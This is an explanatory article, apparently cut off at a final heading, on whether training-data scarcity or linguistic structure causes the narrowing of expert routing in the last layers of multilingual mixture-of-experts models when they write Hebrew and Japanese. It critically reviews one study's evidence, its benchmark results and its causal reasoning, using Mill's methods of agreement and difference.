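# Does pre-training frequency or linguistic structure shape how language models produce output in different languages?

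## What is language-specific output computation, and what might cause it?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. Its developers usually train it on far more English than anything else, and the amount of training text varies widely among the other languages. Researchers who have studied the internals of such models find that much of the processing is shared across languages, but that it diverges towards the end. Language-specific output computation is the work, mostly in the last layers, of turning a largely shared internal representation into words of one particular language, such as Hebrew, Japanese or English.

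The computation that produces output looks different for English than for languages with less training data, and it isn't obvious why. Perhaps the model has seen too little of the other languages. Their grammar may also require different computation in the last layers, or they may be too unlike English for the model to reuse what it has learned. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) favoured the first explanation after finding the same narrowing of late computation in Hebrew and Japanese, which differ in script, word formation and syntax.

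### Tokens, layers and the final scoring step

Language models don't operate on words. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary: whole words, parts of words or single characters. Llama 2, an open family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token (a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2, 8,192 in the largest) and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer adds a correction to the vector, computed from the vectors at the current and earlier positions:

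$$x_{\text{out}}(t) = x_{\text{in}}(t) + \Delta(t)$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}(t)$ is the vector at position $t as it enters the layer, $x_{\text{out}}(t)$ is the vector as it leaves, and $\Delta(t)$ is the correction, which depends on the incoming vectors at positions 1 to $t$. A layer's two main parts are attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the vector at each position separately.

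After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Chinese characters get scores even when the model is halfway through a French sentence. The architecture has no switch that sets the language, so the layers have to produce a final vector that gives a high score to the right word in the right language.

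### Reading, meaning, writing

The best-known account of what happens in between is *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). They used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from a middle layer, as if it were the final layer's output, to see which words score highest. Their prompts had one obvious answer. A typical one listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave *fleur* ("flower") and left the Chinese blank. For the Chinese tests, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could measure the probability of both versions at every layer.

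Neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, with a sharp rise over the last five layers. The 80-layer model had three clear stages. Through layer 40, the lens gave a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. English then dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese from 71 to 80.

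Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the internal vector lines up with the vocabulary as a whole. This stayed at around 20% of the level for a typical token until about layer 70, then climbed to 30%. So most of what the middle layers carry has no direct bearing on the next word, in English or any other language. They proposed that the middle layers hold concepts rather than translate the input into English and back. In their account, these concepts lie closer to English words because English made up 89.70% of the training text. Combined with other work, this became the standard three-stage picture, in which early layers process the input language, middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and late layers produce the output language.

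Later tests also support the writing stage. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) reports similar tests on Llama 2 and on two models that are more multilingual, Aya 23 and Apertus. In all three, the signal of a particular language was weak in the early layers and clearest in the late ones.

Lens results are only observational, though, and stronger evidence comes from changing something inside a model and seeing how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied an internal vector from one run of Llama 2 7B into another. The first run was translating "book" from German into Italian, and the second was translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. When they copied the vector at layers 0 to 11, the second run still produced the Chinese for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it produced the Italian for lemon,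 and from about layer 17 the Italian for book. The output language was therefore determined before the concept, and both were determined with nearly half the network's layers remaining. They also replaced the concept's vector with its average over several languages, and translation improved, which is hard to explain if the model represents the concept separately for each language.

At least in translation prompts, the model has usually settled which language to write well before its final layers, and the late computation finds that language's word for the concept. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that switch language in mid-answer, similarly distinguishes a process that maintains the target language from one that represents meaning. The late computation is necessary. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which examines a model that answers questions about images,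 the experimenters replaced the output of the late feed-forward networks with its average over prompts in all languages, and French and German answers fell back to English.

Training experiments also locate the writing stage in the last layers. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (Salim, Ku and Pao) taught Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese by training only some of its layers. Training the last ten layers was enough for high accuracy when translating single words into the new languages, while training the first ten achieved nothing. The result was reversed for translation out of the new languages. The runs on the last layers also trained the scoring step, so their success can't be attributed to the layers alone. *CoCo-CoLa* (Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) took models that had learned a question-answering task in English and trained only their final layers on French. These models then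 kept to French, and answered correctly, about as well as models with full training in French.

The account of the middle layers has needed more revision. Bayazit and colleagues found that English is less prominent there in models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. It was weaker in Aya 23 than in Llama 2, and weaker still in Apertus. They also found that the logit lens, which shows what a vector would decode to, gives more English than a method that identifies which language's cluster the vector falls in. Other languages can also appear in the middle layers alongside English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that, with English recordings and English prompts, 52.6% of an audio model's top middle-layer readouts were English words and 38.5% were Chinese.

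The middle layers also carry information about which language a sentence is in. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and compared their internal vectors in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. In the first, eighth and last layers, about 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. This is only one small model, and it doesn't necessarily use all the information that a researcher can recover from its vectors. Still, the result means that the middle layers are "shared" only in the sense that languages can have some of the same features for meaning, while the vectors also identify the language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of such shared features. When researchers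 asked the model Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a feature for largeness, before the answer took the form of a word in the language of the question.

### Experts and routers

In each layer of an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and converts the scores into probabilities. It sends the token to the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities (top-$K$ selection), and the layer combines their outputs, typically as a weighted sum. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which recurs in this research, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers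 and uses eight per token. Only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are used for any one token.

This design makes it easier to study languages because researchers can record which experts the router picks. They can compare, for example, the experts used in layer 47 for Hebrew and English translations of the same text. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in four models in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* and found the three-stage shape again. Routing for other languages differed most from English in the first and last layers and was more similar in the middle. The shape was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, a model with English-only training, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

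Without a constraint, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, a training penalty that grows as the use of experts becomes more uneven. Training is sensitive to the weight of this penalty. When Bar Joseph and colleagues trained models further on Hebrew, the routing adapted much less to the new data with a weight of zero, and the training error spiked early and recovered slowly with a weight of 0.02. They settled on 0.002. The penalty is based on total expert use across the training mixture, so if a language supplies one token in a thousand, all its tokens can go to a handful of experts while barely changing the totals.

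Two kinds of later training increase the amount of a language that a model has seen without changing the language's grammar, so they come closer to an experiment on the cause than any comparison between languages does. Continual pre-training takes a finished base model and continues training it to predict raw text, using a large new corpus. Bar Joseph and colleagues used a corpus of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, including the English to keep the model from losing what it already knew. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts with answers and usually uses far less text. Salim and colleagues used 52,000 machine-translated instructions.

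### Counting the experts a language uses

The main measure of narrowing is usage entropy. Run a body of text in one language through the model and, for one layer, let $p_i$ be the fraction of all expert assignments that go to expert $i$. Then, with $N$ experts,

$$H_{\text{usage}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Usage entropy $H$ is measured in bits, and $2^{H}$ is the effective number of experts, the number that would give the same entropy if the text used them all equally. With 128 experts the maximum is 7 bits, since $2^7 = 128$. At 5 bits the effective number is 32. Each lost bit halves the effective number, so differences that look small on a chart can be large. In a model with eight experts per token the minimum is 3 bits, reached when every token goes to the same eight. Deep-layer routing collapse is a sharp fall in usage entropy in the last layers for one language.

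Another quantity has nearly the same name and behaves quite differently. Per-token routing entropy applies the same formula to the router's probabilities for a single token, and then averages over tokens. It measures how undecided the router is about each token, and is silent on whether different tokens go to different places. Take a layer with four experts, one expert per token, and a text of four tokens:

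| The router's probabilities | Per-token routing entropy | Usage entropy | Effective experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% on one expert, a different one for each token | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 4 |
| 97% on expert 1 for every token | 0.24 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
| 28% on expert 1 and 24% on each of the others, for every token | 2.00 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

Neither measure can substitute for the other. In the first row, the router assigns a high probability to one expert for each token, but the text as a whole still uses every expert in the layer. In the last row, the experts' probabilities are almost equal, but expert 1's is always slightly higher, so it receives every token.

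The distinction matters because the two main groups measured different things. Bar Joseph and colleagues report usage entropy. Bandarkar and colleagues report per-token entropy, and found that it drops across the layers for every language, faster for languages other than English, and steeply in the final layer. That result alone is compatible with both the first and second rows of the table. But they also drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each sequence and compared the sets of experts that the two tokens used. In the last layers, the overlap was much higher for other languages than for English, which points to the second row, at least within a passage.

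### Three kinds of frequency

Researchers who attribute an effect to frequency can mean several quantities, including a language's pre-training share, which is the fraction of training tokens in that language, and the absolute number of those tokens. Chinese made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's training data, but that was still 2.6 billion of two trillion tokens. The same share of Qwen3's roughly 36 trillion tokens would be about 47 billion. The absolute number should matter if the late layers simply need enough training text in a language to learn to write it. The share should matter if languages compete for the same parameters or for influence over a load-balancing penalty.

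The remaining kind of frequency is token frequency, how often a single token occurs in the training data, and it can differ from the other two. The token "an" occurs in English, French and German, so it is common even if one of those languages is rare. Token frequency also depends on the tokenizer, so a rare language can consist of very common tokens. Suppose a model sees a billion tokens of some language. If they are spread over 50,000 vocabulary items, each item occurs 20,000 times on average. If the tokenizer has only 500 items for that script, mostly single letters, each occurs two million times on average.

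Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute their finding to "token frequency statistics in pre-training", but they argue from Hebrew's small fraction of the data and the few contexts in which the model had to write it. Their claim is therefore about the share or amount of Hebrew in the data, which is different from the frequency of individual tokens.

### What belongs to the language itself

Script, or writing system, should be considered separately from grammar as a possible cause, because a language can change its script and keep everything else. Script strongly affects how a tokenizer splits text. It may also link languages that have no common ancestor. Martins and Dunn cite earlier work by Tang and colleagues in which around a quarter of the neurons active on a Japanese task were also active on Chinese tasks, and Japanese borrows many of its characters from Chinese.

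Morphology is the way a language builds words. Hebrew words take many forms, and Japanese strings endings together. A model writing in such a language has to choose among many forms of a word where English has two or three, and the late layers plausibly make this choice. Word order determines what the model must have computed by the time it writes a given word. For example, Japanese puts the verb at the end of the clause, while English puts it near the middle.

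Distance from English is a relation between two languages rather than a property of one, and it matters only because English dominates the training data. For a model trained mostly on Chinese text, the relevant distance would presumably be from Chinese. An effect of distance would therefore be partly an effect of the mix of languages in the training data, even though it looks like a fact about the language.

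Language relatedness does affect how models work internally. Bandarkar and colleagues found that related pairs such as Bengali and Assamese have much more similar routing than unrelated pairs such as Bengali and French, even in the middle layers. They acknowledge that this complicates their comparison of routing with language ability, but judge that it explains only a small part of the trend. *LangFIR* (2026) cites work by Gurgurov and colleagues showing that steering directions cluster by language family. These directions are vectors that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its output towards a chosen language.

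### The two explanations

According to the frequency explanation, a language has distinctive output computation because the model was trained on little text in that language. The late layers had many chances to learn varied ways of writing English but few for Hebrew. If this is right, training on more Hebrew should make its output computation less distinctive, and two languages with equal data should have similar output computation however different their grammars are.

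According to the typology explanation, a language's structure causes language-specific output computation, even when the amount of data is equal. A model trained on balanced data should then still show differences between languages, and its output computation should be similar for languages with similar morphology or word order. Script could also cause differences, independently of grammar and the amount of data. More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a language with many word forms may need more text before a model can write it well, in which case the effect of data depends on structure.

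The effects of pre-training frequency and linguistic structure are hard to separate by surveying existing models, because the languages with little data in English-centred training sets are often also far from English. The informative cases are languages that break this pattern, such as Chinese, which is distant from English but plentiful in the training data of many recent models, or Icelandic, which is a fairly close relative of English but has few speakers and little text.

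Llama 2 was trained on similar amounts of German (3.4 billion tokens) and Chinese (2.6 billion), but only German is closely related to English and shares its alphabet. When Wendler and colleagues had the model repeat a word, their simplest task, the probability of the Chinese word rose through the layers alongside that of its English equivalent or ahead of it. In the other languages, including German, the English word rose first. Linguistic properties could explain this difference better than the small gap in training data, but Wendler and colleagues suspected the tokenizer, because every Chinese test word was a single token, compared with 43% of the German ones.

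## What did the comparison of Hebrew and Japanese find?

Bar Joseph and colleagues studied Hebrew and Japanese, which behave alike despite having very different grammars. German and Chinese, by contrast, behaved differently with similar amounts of data in Llama 2. After finding deep-layer routing collapse in Hebrew, the researchers looked for it in Japanese to see whether it was specific to Hebrew. They also examined models with further training in each language to see whether more data would undo the collapse.

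### The models and the text

The Hebrew tests used two base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. One was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba trained on text in 119 languages, including Hebrew. The other was Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which the chip company NVIDIA trained on about 25 trillion tokens. It is about the same size as the Qwen model (31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.5 billion are active for any one token), but only 23 of its 52 layers contain experts. Another 23 are Mamba-2 layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of referring back to every earlier token, and the remaining six are attention layers. Besides 15 main non-English languages, NVIDIA's data included four others, Hebrew among them, whose text came only from Wikipedia and a web collection called FineWeb-2.

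Nemotron also has a shared expert that processes every token whatever the router picks, so routing statistics don't show any Hebrew processing that happens there. Bar Joseph and colleagues describe five routed experts and one shared expert per token, but NVIDIA lists six routed experts and two shared ones. If the analysis recorded only the top five, it missed one of the router's choices for every token. This would affect both languages, so it probably matters little for the gap between them.

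Both models processed a sample of 1,300 parallel passages from TED talks and from FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences that Bandarkar and colleagues also used. The Japanese passages were translations of the same material, which kept the subject matter the same across languages. This is important because experts can specialise in topics as well as languages. The reported sizes don't quite fit together, though. At 250 to 350 words each, the passages would contain at least 325,000 words per language, but the paper reports only 100,000 to 160,000 tokens per language, and a word is normally at least one token. Cutting each passage off after about a hundred tokens would explain the difference.

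Each model processed every passage separately, so it had no English in its context while it processed Hebrew. At every expert layer, added code intercepted the router's input vector and recomputed the router's scores and probabilities. For each expert, layer and language, the researchers recorded the average probability and the fraction of tokens for which the expert was among the top $K$, excluding padding and formatting tokens. The models processed existing text rather than generating their own. But a language model predicts the next token at every position, so the last layers were still producing predictions, as they do during generation.

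### Measuring inequality and language preference

Alongside usage entropy, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unequally a layer's experts share the tokens. Sort the $N$ experts by the number of tokens they receive, from the smallest count $c_1$ to the largest $c_N$. Then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i - N - 1)\, c_i}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

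The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts receive the same number of tokens, and it approaches 1 as a single expert receives all of them. Four experts with 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. In Qwen3, where each token goes to eight of 128 experts, the highest possible value is 0.94, when every token goes to the same eight. Entropy usually falls as the Gini coefficient rises, so agreement between the two measures is only a modest check on the result.

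Neither measure shows whether Hebrew and English use the *same* experts. For that, the researchers introduced the Language Specificity Index (LSI). Let $h_i$ be the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ on Hebrew tokens, and $e_i$ the average on English tokens:

$$\text{LSI}_i = \frac{h_i - e_i}{h_i + e_i}$$

If an expert's average probability is 0.012 for Hebrew and 0.008 for English, its index is 0.004 / 0.020 = 0.2. The researchers call an expert Hebrew-specific above 0.1, English-specific below −0.1 and shared in between, so this one is Hebrew-specific. An index of 0.1 requires a probability only about 22% higher for Hebrew than for English, so an expert can count as Hebrew-specific and still process a lot of English.

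The way the researchers aggregated the index is a bigger problem. Qwen3 has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, but the published counts add up to 128 because the researchers averaged the index across layers for each expert number. Expert 5 in layer 3 and expert 5 in layer 47 are separate networks that share only a number, so a strong preference for Hebrew in one can cancel a preference for English in the other. The counts also can't show what happens in the last layers, where the collapse occurs. They are best read as a rough indication of how far a whole model separates two languages.

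### The same drop in both languages

In most layers of the Qwen3 base model, usage entropy was about 5.0 to 5.5 bits out of a possible 7 for both Hebrew and English, which corresponds to an effective number of 32 to 45 experts. English was slightly higher in most layers. In the final layers, Hebrew entropy fell sharply, while English had no comparable drop. The Gini coefficient was similar for the two languages through most of the network, then rose steeply for Hebrew near the end. The researchers show the drop in entropy in charts but don't state how many bits Hebrew lost, so it's hard to judge from their text how severe the drop is.

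Nemotron spread its tokens more evenly across experts overall, and its entropy varied more from layer to layer. The researchers suggest that the layers between its expert layers disturb the routing. But Hebrew entropy dropped at the end of this model too. The researchers also compared the two languages' patterns of expert use in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns are proportional and 0 when they have no experts in common. The average across layers was 0.724 in Qwen3 and 0.818 in Nemotron, and the last layers had the lowest similarity in both.

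This bottleneck had been partly documented before, although Bar Joseph and colleagues call it "previously undocumented". Bandarkar and colleagues had already found the steep final-layer drop in per-token routing entropy, and had suggested that a small set of experts specialises in writing in languages other than English. Bar Joseph and colleagues add a direct count of how a body of Hebrew text spreads over the experts, and evidence on how further training changes that spread.

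Qwen3 was the only model tested on Japanese. Unlike Hebrew, Japanese strings endings together, puts the verb last, mixes three scripts and doesn't separate words with spaces. Even so, entropy for Japanese stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and then fell sharply near the end, as it had for Hebrew. The Gini coefficient climbed through the network and spiked in the last layers.

The expert counts were also similar. In the Hebrew comparison, 28 of the 128 experts were Hebrew-specific, 44 were English-specific and 56 were shared. In the Japanese comparison, 25 were Japanese-specific, 36 were English-specific and 67 were shared. The researchers call these distributions "nearly identical", which overstates the similarity, since 52% of the experts were shared in the Japanese comparison and 44% in the Hebrew one. They describe the Japanese collapse as "quantitatively consistent" with the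 Hebrew one in the abstract, but as "qualitatively similar" in the results section. "Qualitatively similar" fits better, because they compare the shapes of the curves and give no figure for the size of either drop.

They also state that Japanese is about as underrepresented as Hebrew in large training corpora. They don't give either language's share of Qwen3's training data, although the comparison depends on it.

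### What more Hebrew and Japanese text changed

To test whether more data would fix the routing, the researchers continued pre-training both base models on their mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English. The Nemotron version appears to be Hebatron, a Hebrew-specialised model with the same base and the same scores on two benchmarks. *HEBATRON* (Kayzer, Revital and colleagues, 2026) describes that model's development, and its authors include all five researchers from the routing study. Hebatron's model card (PwC Israel, MAFAT and AWS, *HEBATRON*) lists 75.5 billion tokens of formal text, 3.36 billion of colloquial text and 20.4 billion of long documents, which add up to about 99 billion tokens, or 0.4% of what NVIDIA used for pre-training.

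For Japanese, the researchers used a model that another group, the Swallow team, had already trained. *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) reports that the team started from the same Qwen3 base and continued training on 200 billion tokens, nearly half of them Japanese web text.

In Qwen3, Hebrew entropy rose in nearly every layer and exceeded English entropy in most of them, perhaps because Hebrew made up the larger part of the new mixture. It still dropped visibly in the last layers, but less than before. In Nemotron, Hebrew entropy exceeded English entropy in nearly every expert layer, and the collapse in the final layers largely disappeared. The Swallow model's Japanese entropy stayed stable through the last layers, and its spike in inequality was much smaller than the base model's.

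Experts also became less specific to one language, as the counts show:

| Model and language | Specific to Hebrew or Japanese | Specific to English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base, Hebrew | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3 after continual pre-training, Hebrew | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron base, Hebrew | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron after continual pre-training, Hebrew | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Nemotron after supervised fine-tuning, Hebrew | 2 | 3 | 123 |
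| Qwen3 base, Japanese | 25 | 36 | 67 |
| Qwen3 Swallow, Japanese | 23 | 20 | 85 |

In Qwen3, the number of English-specific experts changed more than the number specific to Hebrew or Japanese. In the Hebrew comparison, the number of shared experts rose by 31, while English-specific experts fell by 25 and Hebrew-specific ones by six. In the Japanese comparison, shared experts rose by 18, while English-specific experts fell by 16 and Japanese-specific ones by two. So the further training seems mainly to have turned experts that had favoured English into shared ones. This fits the researchers' finding that Hebrew text began to activate experts that it had barely activated before.

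Nemotron changed more than Qwen3. The average similarity between its Hebrew and English routing rose from 0.818 to 0.957. The researchers suggest that Nemotron's hybrid design makes routing easier to correct, but they treat this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in their training data, number of expert layers, routing settings and use of a shared expert.

These results are the study's best evidence that the amount of data matters. Hebrew grammar was the same before and after training, yet the collapse shrank or disappeared, so no fixed feature of Hebrew makes the collapse unavoidable in these models. Such a feature could still make Hebrew more prone to collapse when data is scarce, and it could explain part of the drop that remained in Qwen3.

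The results also depended on the load-balancing weight used in training. The researchers tested three weights. With a weight of zero, the experts' assignments stayed closer to those of the original model, and the routing adapted much less to the new text.

This result complicates the frequency explanation because the correction seems to have depended partly on a penalty for leaving experts idle. If a shortage of Hebrew text were the whole cause, extra Hebrew text should have corrected much of the routing without that penalty. The penalty is hard to avoid when Hebrew supplies 60% of the tokens and those tokens keep going to only a few experts. The researchers describe the zero-penalty run in words and give no entropy values or expert counts for it, so it's unclear how much of the correction came from the text and how much from the penalty.

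### Why fine-tuning gave mixed results

In Nemotron, supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well without prior continual pre-training. Hebrew entropy stayed stable through the last layers and exceeded English entropy in nearly every expert layer, although it was lower throughout than after continual pre-training. The similarity between Hebrew and English routing reached 0.926.

By contrast, Shisa-Qwen3-30B, a Japanese-English model fine-tuned from the same Qwen3 base, improved slightly on that base in the middle layers. In the last layers, it was almost indistinguishable from the base, with the same final entropy and Gini coefficient. Since Swallow and Shisa share an architecture and a starting point, the researchers use them as a controlled comparison of continual pre-training and fine-tuning, and conclude that continual pre-training corrects routing more reliably.

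But the two models also differ in how much text they were trained on. Shisa AI's *shisa v2 unphi4 14b*, the model card for a sister model, lists about 360,000 fine-tuning samples, or roughly 420 million tokens. If Shisa-Qwen3 used a similar amount, Swallow was trained on nearly 500 times as much. Shisa may then have failed to repair the last layers because it was trained on too little Japanese text. That would fit the frequency explanation well, but it would be little evidence about fine-tuning as a method. The two methods also overlap, because the Swallow team mixed instruction and reasoning examples into continual pre-training.

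The amount of data might also explain why fine-tuning did so much more for Nemotron. Bar Joseph and colleagues fine-tuned it "directly on the Hebrew-enriched corpus" but don't say how much of the corpus they used. Hebatron's fine-tuning stage, which followed continual pre-training, used 2 million Hebrew and English samples, more than five times as many as Shisa AI lists for the sister model. If the fine-tuned Nemotron received a similar number, the two fine-tuning experiments would differ in language, architecture and amount of data, any of which could explain the different results.

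### Benchmark scores

If the collapse limits what a model can do in Hebrew or Japanese, repairing it should improve performance. Average scores did rise in all five comparisons, but individual tasks moved in both directions:

| Comparison | Average before and after | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew, Qwen3, continual pre-training | 61.85 → 62.70 | Translation, +7.3 | Inference between sentences (SNLI), −6.9 |
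| Hebrew, Nemotron, continual pre-training | 65.61 → 68.00 | Israeli trivia, +14.0 | Sentiment, −4.9 |
| Hebrew, Nemotron, fine-tuning | 64.40 → 65.60 | Mathematics (GSM8K), +12.0 | Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag), −18.0 |
| Japanese, Qwen3, continual pre-training | 59.83 → 61.54 | Translation from English and knowledge of Japan (JamC-QA), both +6.3 | HellaSwag, −4.0 |
| Japanese, Qwen3, fine-tuning | 75.93 → 76.38 | Science questions (ARC), +8.5 | GSM8K, −9.3 |

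The results only weakly support the researchers' view that continual pre-training, which corrected the routing more fully, brought broad gains, whereas fine-tuning only "redistributed" abilities, improving some at the expense of others. After continual pre-training on Hebrew, Qwen3 improved on three tasks and got worse on three, including Israeli trivia, even though it now used more of its experts for Hebrew. Nemotron's average rose by 2.4 points, but nearly all of that came from the trivia test. Its average on the other five tasks was 67.1 both before and after.

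The trivia gain also has a simpler explanation than routing. A model trained on tens of billions of additional words of Hebrew will learn facts about Israel, however its router distributes those words. The Swallow team also trained a dense version of Qwen3, which has no router. The finished dense model scored 3.9 points above its baseline on JamC-QA, compared with 3.6 for the finished mixture-of-experts model, so knowledge of Japan can evidently improve without any change in expert routing.

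Small differences in average score can also come from other training choices. When Kayzer and colleagues reversed the order of Hebatron's training material, which normally runs from easy to hard, its aggregate benchmark score was 3 points lower, a larger difference than any of the average gains in the table.

The fine-tuning comparisons are even harder to interpret because their "before" models are the developers' own instruction-following versions, not base models. NVIDIA's had already been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Comparisons with these models show how one team's training recipe differs from another's, but don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning a base model or of the routing.

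Bar Joseph and colleagues also contradict their own results. When they discuss Shisa's uneven scores, they write that fine-tuning did not correct the collapse in the Hebrew case either, and they take the parallel as support for a direct link from routing to performance. But their entropy results show that fine-tuning did correct the collapse in Nemotron. The uneven Hebrew scores therefore appeared without a collapse in the last layers, which counts against that link.

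### How the causal claim grew stronger

The researchers describe the cause of the collapse with varying confidence. In their results for the base models, they call the Hebrew pattern "consistent with the hypothesis" that low representation in pre-training contributes to it. After adding Japanese, they describe underrepresentation as "a contributing factor rather than any language-specific property", which is cautious about the role of underrepresentation but rules out the main alternative explanation. In their summary of the Japanese results, they call routing imbalance "a systematic consequence" of how much data each language had.

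The strongest claim comes in the discussion, where they take the replication in Japanese to suggest that the collapse is "driven by token frequency statistics in pre-training" and not by anything intrinsic to either language. They hedge this claim with the word "suggesting", and in the conclusion they refer only to "initial cross-linguistic evidence". The strong and cautious versions all rest on the same evidence, which is the resemblance between Hebrew and Japanese and the effects of further training. Whether such a resemblance can identify a cause is a separate question.

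They also didn't test their proposed mechanism, that the router had too few Hebrew contexts to develop varied routes through the last layers. Testing it would have required varying the amount of Hebrew in pre-training or tracking how the router changed during training.

They acknowledge that the study covers only two languages besides English and two model families, both at about 30 billion parameters. The controlled comparison of continual pre-training and fine-tuning covers only one architecture and one language. They also warn that TED talks represent a single style of language, and that differences in how the tokenizer splits Hebrew, Japanese and English may affect the routing statistics.

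The methods section lists four planned checks that would help with some of these concerns. The first was to confirm that the differences between languages in the last layers exceed one standard deviation across passages. The second was to split each language's text randomly in half and compare the halves as if they were different languages, which would show how large a gap arises by chance. The third was to report how finely the tokenizer splits each language, and the fourth was to repeat the expert counts with other LSI thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.20.

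The charts include bands of one standard deviation, but the paper doesn't report the results of any of the four checks. It refers to supplementary materials for training curves and additional metrics, but the published file ends with the reference list, and no supplement with these results can be found. The missing tokenizer statistics matter most, because the tokenizer alone, rather than grammar or the amount of training data, could produce narrow routing. One of the two planned statistics, tokens per stretch of text between spaces, would also have been of little use for Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The paper lists these statistics among its controls but leaves controlling for tokenization to future work.

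## What can be inferred when two unrelated languages show the same pattern?

Bar Joseph and colleagues move from resemblance to cause in a sentence or two, but the step depends on several assumptions. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. In the Qwen3 base model, routing collapses in the last layers for Hebrew but not for English.
2. It also collapses for Japanese.
3. Hebrew and Japanese are unrelated and differ greatly in script and grammar.
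4. Both are scarce in the training data, to a similar degree.
5. The two collapses have the same cause.
6. Scarcity is the only relevant thing that Hebrew and Japanese share and English lacks.
7. Therefore, scarcity causes the collapse.

The researchers observed both collapses, and few linguists would dispute that the languages are unrelated. The researchers also say that the two languages are similarly scarce in the pre-training data, but they give no figures. Their conclusion follows only if the collapses have the same cause and scarcity is the only relevant thing the languages share, and they state neither assumption.

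### Agreement and difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, called this kind of reasoning the method of agreement. If two occurrences of an effect have only one preceding circumstance in common, that circumstance looks like the cause, because the effect has occurred without each of the others. Here the effect is the collapse and the shared circumstance is scarcity. The circumstances that differ might include Hebrew's way of forming words and its habit of leaving out vowels in writing, and Japanese's verb-final order and mixture of scripts.

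Mill thought the method weak because one effect can have several causes. C may have produced the effect in the first case and E in the second, with A irrelevant to both. He called this the method's "characteristic imperfection" and held that two instances give "at most only a slight probability" in favour of A. More instances help if they are varied enough. If output collapsed in ten languages that had nothing in common except scarce training data, anyone who denied that scarcity was the cause would need up to ten separate causes to explain the collapses.

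Mill put more trust in the method of difference, which compares two cases that differ only in whether A is present. He also warned against counting instances without asking what each one rules out. In his view, a single instance that lacks a circumstance shared by all the earlier ones is worth more than any number of repetitions. By that standard, a third rare language with a non-Latin script would add little to the evidence from Hebrew and Japanese, but a rare language that uses the Latin alphabet would add a lot.

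The study does contain a contrast, because the collapse doesn't occur in English. Mill's joint method uses such negative cases, but it requires several that have nothing in common except the absence of the suspected cause, and English is only one case. English isn't scarce in the training data, but it also differs from Hebrew and Japanese in its writing system, in how the tokenizer treats it, and in its dominance of the model's training.

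Political scientists call the method of agreement the "most different systems" design. A researcher picks countries that differ in almost everything but have the same outcome, and looks for what else they have in common. In *The logic of comparative social inquiry*, Przeworski and Teune (1970) compare this design with a "most similar systems" design. *Why Do We Compare?* summarises the second design as starting from systems that are alike in as many features as possible and explaining the differences between them.

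Burnham, in *Comparative Methods*, describes the aim of Przeworski and Teune's approach as removing proper names and reasoning in terms of variables. Doing this to Hebrew and Japanese makes them look much less different:

| Variable | Hebrew | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word formation | Consonant roots in vowel patterns | Strings of endings | Few endings |
| Usual place of the verb | Middle of the clause | End of the clause | Middle of the clause |
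| Spaces between words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Latin alphabet | No | No | Yes |
| Related to English | No | No | n/a |
| Test text | Translated | Translated | Mostly original |
| Share of training data | Very small | Small | Largest |

Hebrew and Japanese differ on the features in the top three rows, so the comparison can rule those out as explanations for a shared pattern. Both languages differ from English on the features in the bottom four, and the comparison can't distinguish between those explanations.

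### What the Japanese result rules out

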